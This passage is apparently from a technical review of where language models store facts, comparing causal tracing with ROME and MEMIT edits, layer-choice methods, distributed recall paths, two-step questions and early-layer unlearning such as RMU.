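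Editing a layer above those that store the fact can work in the same way, as long as later attention layers can still carry the result to the end of the prompt. Hase and colleagues call this overriding, and suggest that ROME can override the information accumulated across 5 or 10 layers by changing a single layer outside that range.

Meng and colleagues' own tracing results suggest the same. Restoring the output of just one MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once to get their main results. If a single layer contributes so little to the original answer, ROME's success at a single layer is unlikely to come from replacing what that layer used to supply. The new value must also outweigh the contributions of the other layers.

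Benz and colleagues used the logit lens to read GPT-2 XL's hidden states as vocabulary tokens for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, the first token related to South Africa to enter the top ten was "Cape", at layer 39 of 48, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token from layer 24. They argue that a real update of the stored fact should surface at about the same depth as the original, so its appearance 15 layers earlier suggests a different route. This is only one prompt, and the logit lens is unreliable, but the comparison uses the same lens on the same sentence.

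Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store any given fact and that some of them happen to do so. This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle MLP layers, but that conjecture relied on a finding that the order of layers matters little. Hase and colleagues cite a contrary finding, that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, so they consider their own hypothesis surprising. Successful edits aren't evidence for either view over the other, because an edit would override the old answer in both cases.

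### Choosing a layer by its gradients

If tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, an alternative is to try every layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) did this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* for three models and five datasets, using R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. They found the layer with the highest editing success for each fact, and the single layer that did best on average across each dataset. They call that single layer golden if its results come close to those from choosing the best layer for each fact.

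Editing the same fixed layer for every fact usually worked almost as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, the fixed layer reached 98.7% in GPT-2 XL and 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. The differences were larger on WikiBio, where the edits are longer passages. There the fixed layer reached 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma3-12B, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% for the best layer per fact. In five of the fifteen combinations, the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison favors the best layer per fact, because that layer is chosen after the results are known.

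The best layers to edit were similar across datasets but were in different parts of the three models. An editor can therefore find a good layer from a small sample of facts, but can't reuse that layer number in another model.

To avoid trying every layer, Datta and colleagues developed Layer Gradient Analysis. For each fact $i$ in a sample, they calculate how a small change to the weights $\theta_L$ of layer $L$ would affect the model's error on the old answer $o_i$ and on the new answer $o_i^*$. They then choose the layer with the highest total

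$$\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(o_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(o_i^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the error. A layer scores highly when its weights strongly affect both answers in similar directions. If the two gradients are $(3, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, the product is 6. If both are $(1, 0)$, it is only 1, although they agree perfectly, so the size of the gradients matters as well as their agreement.

In GPT-2 XL, the gradient method improved the overall editing score by an average of 1.9% over layers chosen by causal tracing, a modest gain. It ran about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. The comparison with randomly chosen layers on the zsRE dataset is more revealing:

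| Model | Edited prompt, random layers | Edited prompt, gradient choice | Paraphrase, random layers | Paraphrase, gradient choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4% | 98.5% | 59.2% | 81.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0% | 95.4% | 76.9% | 88.0% |

The figures for randomly chosen layers are averages over only three layers per model. Even so, in LLaMA2-7B, editing a random layer was almost as good as editing a carefully chosen one for changing the answer to the edited prompt. The choice of layer mattered more for whether the model still gave the new answer when the prompt was reworded. This fits the idea of overriding, since an edit to almost any layer can force a new answer to one prompt, but edits to some layers also work on more rewordings of it.

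Datta and colleagues also found that tracing beats random choice. This is compatible with Hase et al., because tracing averaged over many facts can identify a good region to edit even if it can't rank the layers for a single fact. The golden layers show that good places to intervene are unevenly distributed across the model, and Datta and colleagues infer that knowledge relevant to editing is too. But the layers that tracing picks out vary from fact to fact, while one editing layer suits nearly all facts, so the good places to intervene probably depend more on how the model processes text than on where each fact is stored.

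### Traces that move with the wording

If a fact were stored in one layer, tracing it should lead to that layer for every wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues tried several wordings in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
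| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |

For the Eiffel Tower, the traced layer moves from 25% to 42% of the way up the model. Benz and colleagues call these cases exploratory, and the traces tended to fall in the same general region. These cases are stronger evidence against using a trace to pick out a single layer than against the claim that the middle of the model matters.

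The Space Needle prompts also suggest that a simple word association can look like a fact stored in early layers. When "downtown" was at the end of the prompt, "Seattle" was among the ten leading tokens by layer 2 or 3 of 48. When the researchers moved "downtown" away from the end, the early "Seattle" disappeared. They suspect a simple association between the two words.

The token that mattered also varied across Meng and colleagues' individual traces. The link between Windows Media Player and Microsoft depended on "Windows", the first word of the name, although ROME always writes at the last subject token.

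### Tracing and editing in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo compared tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, the two diffusion models that Guo and colleagues studied. They moved a MEMIT edit across the model, four layers at a time, and measured how often the model then generated the new answer. In LLaDA, editing success closely matched the tracing effect, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success did not follow the same pattern. Poor tracing probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because two other localisation methods agreed with Dream's traces at 0.98.

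The figure for LLaDA is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Hase and colleagues because the two studies correlated different things. Park and Jo compared average curves across layers, using separate sets of facts for tracing and editing, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Suppose half of all facts trace to layer 5 and half to layer 9, with broad peaks, while edits work best at layer 7 for every fact. The average trace could then peak at layer 7 and match the editing curve, even though no individual fact's trace peaks there. Park and Jo themselves chose their editing layers by measuring editing success directly.

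They also show that an edit's success depends heavily on how the method fits the new value. Diffusion models fill in a long answer in steps, so after the first step their input includes a partly completed answer. The original procedure fitted the value only to a blank answer. Park and Jo's correction also fits it to answers with some tokens already in place, and leaves the edited layers and the update formula unchanged. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the new answer. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generate text from left to right, so they don't need the correction.

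| Tokens in new answer | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 92 | – | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 99 | 60 | 87 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 97 | 33 | 76 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 95 | 27 | 73 | 34 | 80 |

For four-token answers in LLaDA, success at the same layers rose from 27% to 73%. The lower figure alone could have suggested that the wrong layers had been chosen. Failed edits are therefore no more reliable for showing that a layer lacks a fact than successful edits are for showing that it stores one.

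### Longer answers, collapse and repeated edits

Edits look more dependable on benchmarks than they would be in ordinary use. With LLaDA's tokenizer, 98% of the new answers in CounterFact are a single token, whereas names, dates and titles are often longer. Even with the correction, only 36% of paraphrased prompts in LLaDA and 60% in Dream produced the right four-token answer. But when Park and Jo varied the output length and the number of generation steps after a batch of 500 CounterFact edits, success stayed between 82% and 86% in LLaDA and between 93% and 95% in Dream.

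An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. Datta and colleagues report a score for this, called portability, on zsRE. When their gradient method chose the layers, portability was 48% in GPT-2 XL, 60% in LLaMA2-7B and 52% in Gemma3-12B, far below the success rates on the edited prompts. Meng and colleagues report that even after a successful edit, a model will invent plausible details about the new fact.

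A single edit can also ruin a model. In 2024, Wanli Yang and co-authors found that ROME edits did this when the subject was one token long and came first in the prompt. Benz and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-2 XL by editing the model to place China in Antarctica, using the prompt "China is located on the continent of". The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose fiftyfold. Two similar edits did not cause this damage, one with a multi-token subject, "Sri Lanka", at the start of the prompt, and one with a one-token subject, "Germany", in the middle.

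The cause is the denominator of the ROME formula. The original implementation did not use the averaged key consistently, and the key of a word with nothing before it can be very different from the average. In the two-dimensional example, if one part of the formula used $(1, 0)$ and the other used $(0.001, 1)$, the denominator would be 0.001 instead of 1, making the weight change a thousand times too large. In the China edit, the denominator and the size of the update were both about three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. R-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, which returned both to normal.

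This fault came from the implementation, so it is weak evidence about where models keep facts. Damage from many successive edits is harder to avoid, because each update is calculated to protect the old keys only on average. Akshat Gupta and co-authors reported in 2024 that editing at scale leads to gradual and then catastrophic forgetting. The choice of layer seems to affect how quickly performance declines. When Datta and colleagues made several edits in a row, performance declined less with the layer chosen by their gradient method than with the one chosen by causal tracing.

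## Evidence that facts are spread over several layers

Editing one layer can change a model's answer, but it doesn't show how many layers the model needed to produce the original one. Hochman and colleagues measured how many layers were needed in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each prompt, they looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the name before the model can answer. Most facts needed several layers, and for most facts they also found a second set that worked.

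### Locking and isolating the name

Their first operation, lock, finds the layer at which the model can stop processing the name. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they take the states at "Angela Merkel" after layer $l$ and copy them into every higher layer:

$$h_{\text{name}}^{(l+k)} \leftarrow h_{\text{name}}^{(l)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

The other positions run as usual and can still attend to the frozen name. If the name is frozen too early, the model predicts something generic such as "The". The endpoint is the lowest layer at which the name can be frozen and the model still answers "German". In Hochman and colleagues' worked example, this is layer 9.

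The second operation, isolate, tests which layers up to the endpoint the model needs. It uses states from a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". Suppose the candidate path consists of layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's embedding directly, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. The other layers below layer 8 receive the states for Gates, so any information that later words get from those layers favours "English". If the model still answers "German", it didn't need Merkel's states in those layers.

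The search starts at the embedding and always tries the longest jump first. In the example, jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 works. The search stops when locking the output of the last layer on the path gives "German". A path is minimal if no layer can be dropped from it, though a shorter path through other layers may exist.

### The main path and the alternatives

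Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the endpoint as an upper limit, to see whether the model could also answer through later layers. The table gives averages for both searches.

| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer on the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length, with the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
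| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The main path ends 14% of the way through Llama's layers and 22% of the way through Qwen's, though for some facts it extends to layer 15 or even 20. This agrees with earlier evidence that the early layers do most of the processing of the subject.

Within that range, Llama uses nearly every layer. Its main path ends at layer 4.61 on average, counting from zero, so it could include 5.6 layers, and it includes 4.9 of them. Only 33.1% of Llama's main paths skip a layer, compared with 78.6% of Qwen's. "Non-contiguous" in the paper's title therefore describes Qwen and the alternative paths much better than Llama's main path.

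A model may also need several layers to recall a fact without storing the fact in all of them. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a layer on the path may extract part of the answer, prepare the state for extraction, or convert the result into a usable form. Models also assemble names from tokens in these early layers. A path of five layers could therefore include one that supplies "German" and four that do other work. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the fact is distributed across the weights of several layers, which is plausible, but the path lengths alone don't establish it.

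The endpoint is also easy to misread, because Lock freezes only the name, while the state at "is" continues through all 32 layers of Llama. Merkel's state at layer 5 may therefore not contain the word "German", and the model may work it out later at another position.

Hochman and colleagues found an alternative path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. A path counts as an alternative even if it differs from the main one by a single layer, but the averages show that most alternatives run much deeper. The researchers could also join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer for about a third of the prompts in each model. They consider their counts a lower bound, because a search that always takes the longest jump will miss many combinations of layers.

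Gates's states might have produced these results by interfering with the model's processing. Hochman and colleagues tested this by repeating the search with Merkel's most recent state on the path in place of Gates's states. Path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended even later, at layer 17.73 on average in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. Their explanation is that conflicting information about Gates forces the model to determine Merkel's language earlier. The number of layers needed is therefore more robust than the depth of the alternative path.

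### When the final state is not enough

If the state at the endpoint contained everything the model needs from the name, the earlier states would no longer matter. Hochman and colleagues tested this with four interventions. The table shows how often each one made the model lose the correct answer on the main path.

| States at the name's position | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel's path up to the endpoint, then Gates | 99.50% | 99.40% |
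| Gates up to the endpoint, then Merkel's final state | 44.50% | 56.05% |
| Merkel's final state in path layers and all higher layers | 34.45% | 53.20% |
| Merkel's final state in every layer | 37.00% | 62.65% |

The first result is almost inevitable, because every layer above the endpoint then contains information about Gates. The second result is more informative, since it shows that in about half the cases the final state cannot produce the answer by itself, even when it fills all the higher layers.

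One reason is that the model also uses the name's earlier states when processing later words. In 50.1% of Llama's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer has to pass information from the name to later positions. About 15% of all paths require this as early as layer 0, which surprised Hochman and colleagues because the model should not have computed the answer by then. The later positions may receive part of the name itself, which the model then uses to look up the fact there. That would also spread recall across the model, but the experiment doesn't test it.

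### Backup paths in normal use

All the alternative paths appeared under intervention. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses them to process the name in a normal run or whether they are remnants of training. The lock experiment suggests that the model doesn't depend on the paths for these prompts, because the answer stays the same when the name is frozen at the endpoint and deeper layers can add nothing to it. But the experiment checks only the top answer, so the deeper layers might still make the model more confident.

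According to Hochman and colleagues, tracing and editing disagree because an edit can work by changing any step the computation needs. The paths also illustrate this, since an edit at layer 4 of the example path could work even if "German" only entered at layer 8.

This is a hypothesis, since they made no edits. It implies that edits should work better at layers on the path than at layers the path skips. But in GPT-J, ROME succeeded at nearly every layer Hase and colleagues tried, which overriding explains more simply. Both explanations could be partly right, and comparing edits on and off the path in the same model would help distinguish them.

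### Different weights for different question formats

A model might also use different weights for the same fact depending on how the question is asked, whereas a conventional database would use one record each time. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* with formats such as open questions ("What is the capital city of France?"), sentences with a missing word, multiple choice, and true-or-false statements.

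For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask that selects MLP neurons and attention heads anywhere in the model. Training minimises four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The first term rewards selecting components that are necessary for the fact, so setting them to zero should reduce the model to guessing. The second rewards selecting components that are sufficient for it. To test this, the researchers replace "France" with placeholder letters, restore only the selected components' activations from the normal run, and check whether the model predicts "Paris" again. The third term penalises any effect on other facts in the same format or on the same fact in other formats, and the last keeps the selection small.

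They measured sufficiency as the share of lost accuracy that the selected components recover:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If accuracy is 95% on normal questions, 5% with the placeholder and 77% after patching, the recovery is 72/90, or 80%.

One test of the method in OLMo-2-7B covered 22 facts about countries' official languages. Removing the components for one format lowered accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The pattern also held for other relations and in larger models. In Gemma-2-27B, removing the components lowered accuracy by 10% to 93% in the target format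 and changed it by at most 2% elsewhere.

The researchers first required that the sets for different formats share no neurons, then trained them again without that requirement. The sets still overlapped little. The average overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers.

These results show that each format depends on some components that the others don't need. They are weaker evidence against a shared store, because the training objective penalises any component that several formats need. If one neuron were essential to every question about France's capital, this penalty would strongly push the search to exclude it. Elhelo and colleagues argue that a shared store with a separate readout for each format can't explain their results, since removing a readout would damage every fact in that format. But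 a model could combine a shared store with readouts specific to both fact and format. They reply that such a readout would itself encode which fact it serves. That is reasonable, but it widens the meaning of storage to include part of how the model retrieves the answer.

Training checkpoints provide evidence that doesn't rely on masks. If all formats shared one store, a fact the model could recall in one format should soon become available in any other format it had mastered. In OLMo-3-7B, this did not happen on time for 47.9% of 1,031 combinations of fact and format. Part of the reason may be that some formats require less knowledge. Facts that the model first answered in multiple-choice or true-or-false form carried over to formats other than true-or-false 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it first recalled by producing the answer.

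Step-by-step reasoning can partly compensate for removed components. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the components for one format lowered accuracy on facts about landmarks by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned step by step first. Removing another format's components harmed reasoning more than direct answers. Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to draw on several sets of components, so an edit or deletion tested in one format may leave the old fact retrievable.

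### Two-step questions

Besides interventions, two-step questions can show later layers supplying facts, because they can require the model to look up a second fact after it has identified the person the fact is about. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer it in steps, the model must first find John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono.

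They left out questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as when it already answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes to decode the hidden states into text. For questions that the models answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each person first became readable. The percentages show how often this happened at any layer.

| Model | Layers | First answer (Lennon) at "Imagine" | Final answer (Ono) at "is" |
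|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In every model tested, the first answer becomes readable in earlier layers than the second. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model identifies Lennon in its early layers, passes information about him to the end of the prompt, and looks up his spouse in later layers. If that is right, facts about people must be available in both early and later layers. The exact depths are uncertain, because Patchscopes may complete a lookup that the original layers had only begun.

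This order could explain why models fail on two-step questions even when they can recall each fact separately. By the time the model has identified Lennon, the computation may already be past the layers that could best supply his spouse's name. In four of the six models, the answer to the first step appeared in later layers on failed questions than on successful ones.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, so that the model could use its early layers again. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had failed, at least one combination of layers produced the right answer. The test is lenient, since a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such combinations and only one has to work. Still, it supports the view that early layers can retrieve some facts that later ones can't.

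### When the relation comes after the name

In these questions, "spouse" and "performer" come before "Imagine", so the state at "Imagine" can already reflect both relations. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) uses the harder order, which puts the name first, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". At "Mozart", the model can gather only general information about him, which may include both his mother, Maria, and his father, Leopold.

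In the 32-layer Llama2-7B, Yu and colleagues traced this general information to layers 7 to 20. The model combined it with the relation to select an answer mainly in layers 20 to 31, at the relation and at the end of the prompt. So even a one-step question may depend on later layers when the relation follows the name. Hochman and colleagues mostly used prompts that put the relation first, which may be one reason the main paths they found end so early.

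On 568 two-step questions about people, the model preferred the correct answer 52.3% of the time and the answer to the first step, such as Maria instead of Leopold, 42.4% of the time. Yu and colleagues only partly agree with the explanation that the model runs out of layers. In their account, the second lookup still happens, but too weakly to change the model's preference. On failed questions, late attention copies information about Maria to the end of the prompt at around layer 28. The remaining layers add support for Leopold, but the copied information supports Maria even more.

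They then added a small trained module that lets layer 6 attend to states from higher layers. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In one case they examined, the module brought late-layer states at "mother" back to layer 6 at the end of the prompt, as their account predicts. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

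### Why an early edit can miss the second step

Suppose an editor changes Lennon's spouse by rewriting layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, using the state at "Lennon" as the key. The edit works for "The spouse of John Lennon is". But "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't contain the word "Lennon", and Lennon becomes readable at "Imagine" only at about layer 9. That is after the edited layer, so the edit may never take effect. The model looks up his spouse in later layers, whose weights still support "Yoko Ono".

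An edit to the first step should work better. If the editor changes the performer of "Imagine" to Paul McCartney, the song's title in the prompt can trigger the edit, and later layers can then look up McCartney's spouse as usual.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports this pattern for PMET, an editing method in the same family as ROME. PMET was much more accurate on two-step questions when the edited fact came first than when it came second. The paper attributes the difference to where the model retrieves the fact. The model uses shallow MLP layers at the subject for a direct question, but deeper MLP layers at the last token for the hidden second step. Updating only the shallow layers therefore leaves the fact unchanged in the deeper ones. This probably also partly explains the low portability scores that Datta and colleagues reported for edits.

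Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning may be spread in a similar way. Elhelo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jiahai Feng and co-authors, who found that models store these facts redundantly across layers and that the copies support different kinds of two-step reasoning. Editing one early layer doesn't create these copies.

### Whether a single fact can be localized

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Capability Localization*, concluding that researchers can localize a model's capabilities but not individual facts. They had GPT-4o reword 1,000 CounterFact facts and applied three localization methods to GPT-J. A faithful method should find the same components for every wording of a fact. The paper gives the average overlap twice, with different figures.

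| Method | Overlap in the introduction | Overlap in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 27.5% | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing | 37.3% | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits (chains of components) | 32.7% | 7.2% |

The discrepancy makes the methods hard to compare, but no overlap exceeds 37.3% in either set. The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that different phrasings of a fact have different knowledge neurons.

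The methods' choices of layers overlap little, but more than random choices would. For causal tracing, Huang and colleagues kept the three strongest of GPT-J's 28 layers for each wording. Two random choices of three layers would share about 11% on average, so an overlap of 32.7% is roughly three times chance. The measure also counts only exact matches, so layers 5 to 7 and layers 8 to 10 have no overlap even though they are in the same part of the model.

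Huang and colleagues also repeated the tests that earlier researchers had used to support each method. Doubling the activations of knowledge neurons raised the probability of the answer in 85.1% of cases, but doubling random neurons did so in 72.3%. Setting knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. These figures count how often the probability rose or fell, whereas Dai and colleagues had measured how much it changed, so the two studies are not directly comparable. But the direction of the change is poor evidence that a neuron stores a particular fact. Editing GPT-J at other layers also worked about as well as editing it at the traced layer, as Hase and colleagues had found.

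For capabilities, Huang and colleagues looked for neurons shared by many examples of the same type. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method reached an overlap of 96.42%. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the claim about capabilities, although it studies attention heads rather than neurons. It reports that four capabilities were strongly localized across six models, and more so in larger models.

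The gap between 96% and 37% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the capability method combines many examples, which averages out the peculiarities of each one, while the fact-based methods start from a single sentence. A fairer comparison would combine many wordings and formats of one fact before searching for its neurons. The experiments show that three existing methods fail to localize single facts reliably, but they don't show that every possible method would fail.

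### Early layers as the main route

Most of these results are compatible with early storage, since the early layers could still be the main route even if a backup exists. The evidence supports an early main route for direct questions that put the relation before the name. In both models that Hochman and colleagues tested, the shortest path they found usually ended within the first third of the layers, and the lock experiment shows that the model usually doesn't need to process the name any further after that. Guo and colleagues also recovered nearly all of the effect in LLaDA-8B by restoring the early layers.

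The reply works less well for other kinds of question. Two-step questions seem to use later layers even when no intervention forces the model onto a backup. When the relation follows the name, some processing must happen at later positions. The components used for one question format may also be unnecessary for another. Where the early route is the main one, it is usually a group of layers. Barez and colleagues add that finding an influential layer doesn't explain what the layer does, so even a well-supported main route could consist largely of steps that identify the name.

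The backups matter more for removing a fact than for correcting the answer to a common direct question, where changing the main route may be enough. A model that no longer answers the direct question might still produce the fact in a two-step question, in another format or after reasoning step by step, and testing only the direct question would miss this.

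## Training aimed at early layers

Editing methods calculate a weight change for particular facts. An engineer can instead choose some layers and train them by gradient descent, for example to make the model forget a topic. Early layers look like a good target. Their states are close to known words, so a correct state is easier to specify. The model computes these states before it produces an answer, so a change there can affect everything that follows. Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to alter early layers little, so the change might last.

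Probing supports the point about words. The other two points depend on which weights the training can update and how later training affects them.

### Which weights the training can change

An engineer can train the model on an error measured at an early layer, train only the early weights on an error measured at the output, or only read the early layer with a probe. The table shows what each practice can change in a 32-layer model.

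| Practice | Where the error is measured | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the hidden state at layer 7 | Layer 7 | Embeddings and layers 1–7 |
| Loss on the output, training only layers 2–8 | Output | Layers 2–8 |
| Probe at layer 7 as a monitor | Layer 7 | The probe's own weights |

The limit on a hidden-state loss follows from the order of computation. The state $h^{(l)}$ depends on the embeddings and on the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_l$ of the first $l$ layers, so for any loss $\mathcal{L}$ calculated from that state

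$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h^{(l)})}{\partial \theta_k} = 0 \quad \text{for all } k > l$$

A loss applied at layer 7 does not change the weights of layers 8 to 32, so any facts stored in those weights remain there. Models with tied input and output embeddings are a partial exception, because the loss can change the output layer through the shared embeddings unless the engineer freezes them.

When the loss is computed on the model's output, the error signal passes back through every layer, but only the early-layer weights chosen for training change. The early layers then learn to produce whatever makes the unchanged later layers give the desired answer. They may do this by overriding the old fact, as a ROME edit can.

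*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which experimenters independently choose which layer supplies the loss and which layers the loss updates. A report that someone "trained layer 7" could therefore mean either that the loss came from layer 7 or that training updated layer 7's weights.

### Why the final answer is a poor label

The most obvious label for a factual prompt is its answer, but an early state often can't contain the information needed to predict it. Take three prompts that begin "Angela Merkel's" and continue with "mother tongue is", "birthplace is" and "party is". Because of the causal mask, the state at "Merkel" is the same in all three. A classifier reading that state must therefore give the same probabilities $q$ each time, although the labels are "German", "Hamburg" and "CDU". If the prompts are equally common, the average loss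 is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log q(\text{German}) + \log q(\text{Hamburg}) + \log q(\text{CDU})\big] \ge \log 3$$

The minimum loss, about 1.58 bits, comes from giving each answer a probability of one third. Training on this loss might lead the model to store several of Merkel's attributes in the state, but it can't make the state indicate which one answers the question. If the engineer used only the mother-tongue prompts, training would push the state towards "German" even when the question was about her birthplace.

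Moving the loss to the last token doesn't solve the problem. The relation is available there, but in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J much of the information about the subject arrives only in the middle and upper layers. Before that, the best prediction from an early state is a common answer for the relation.

Putting the relation first removes the conflict at "Merkel", but the label still requires the answer at a layer where the model may only have assembled the name. A label that depends only on the name, such as the entity's identity, is better suited to an early layer's state.

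### Training only the fact-lookup layers

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) measured the error at the output but changed weights only in layers that seem to look up facts. One of its datasets links each of 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. This dataset has only one relation, so the athlete's name determines the answer and the labels don't conflict.

The researchers trained probes to predict each athlete's sport. Accuracy rose fastest in layers 2 to 7 of 28 in Gemma-7B, 2 to 8 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and 2 to 8 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. One term of the loss penalised the unwanted fact, another preserved facts about other athletes, and a third preserved performance on ordinary text.

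The table shows the results of making the models forget which athletes play basketball. All figures are percentages. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching.

| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
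| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

When attribution patching was used to choose what to train, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt but still chose it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions, so results on the original prompt can be misleading. Training the lookup layers avoided this problem, and training the whole model mostly did too. Both methods brought the multiple-choice score below 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. These results are stronger evidence that causal tracing is a poor guide to what to train than that the early layers are special.

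A second task gives better evidence for the lookup layers. Guo, Syed and colleagues trained the models to assign randomly chosen athletes to a wrong sport. To succeed on multiple-choice questions, a model then had to choose the new sport, not just avoid the original one. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to these questions, and they beat the other methods by more than 40 percentage points.

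Their explanation is that tracing tends to select the components that extract an answer from the subject's state, so training those components leaves the underlying fact in place. As evidence, they trained masks that switched off about 6 million weights for CounterFact edits and measured the share removed from each group of components. The causal tracing mask removed 0.11% of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.15% in the extraction MLP layers and 0.13% in the lookup layers. These shares are nearly equal, so they provide little evidence about causal tracing. The whole-model mask fits the explanation better, as it removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.10% in the lookup layers.

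The CounterFact results aren't direct evidence about depth either. The dataset has too many possible answers for a probe to cover easily, so Guo, Syed and colleagues chose its lookup layers by measuring which MLP layers fed the extraction components. Edits to these layers also transferred best to multiple-choice questions, but this selection method doesn't favor early layers over late ones.

### Moving a hidden state away from a topic

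The best-known loss on an early hidden state needs no answer as a label. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The method moves the model's states for texts on a hazardous topic towards a chosen target and holds its states for other texts in place. An early version, called CUT, built the target from the difference between the states for a prompt describing a novice and one describing an expert. The later version, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), uses a random direction. In the notation used here, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss as

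$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta}^{(l)}(x_f) - c\,u \big\rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta}^{(l)}(x_r) - h_{\text{ref}}^{(l)}(x_r) \big\rVert^2$$

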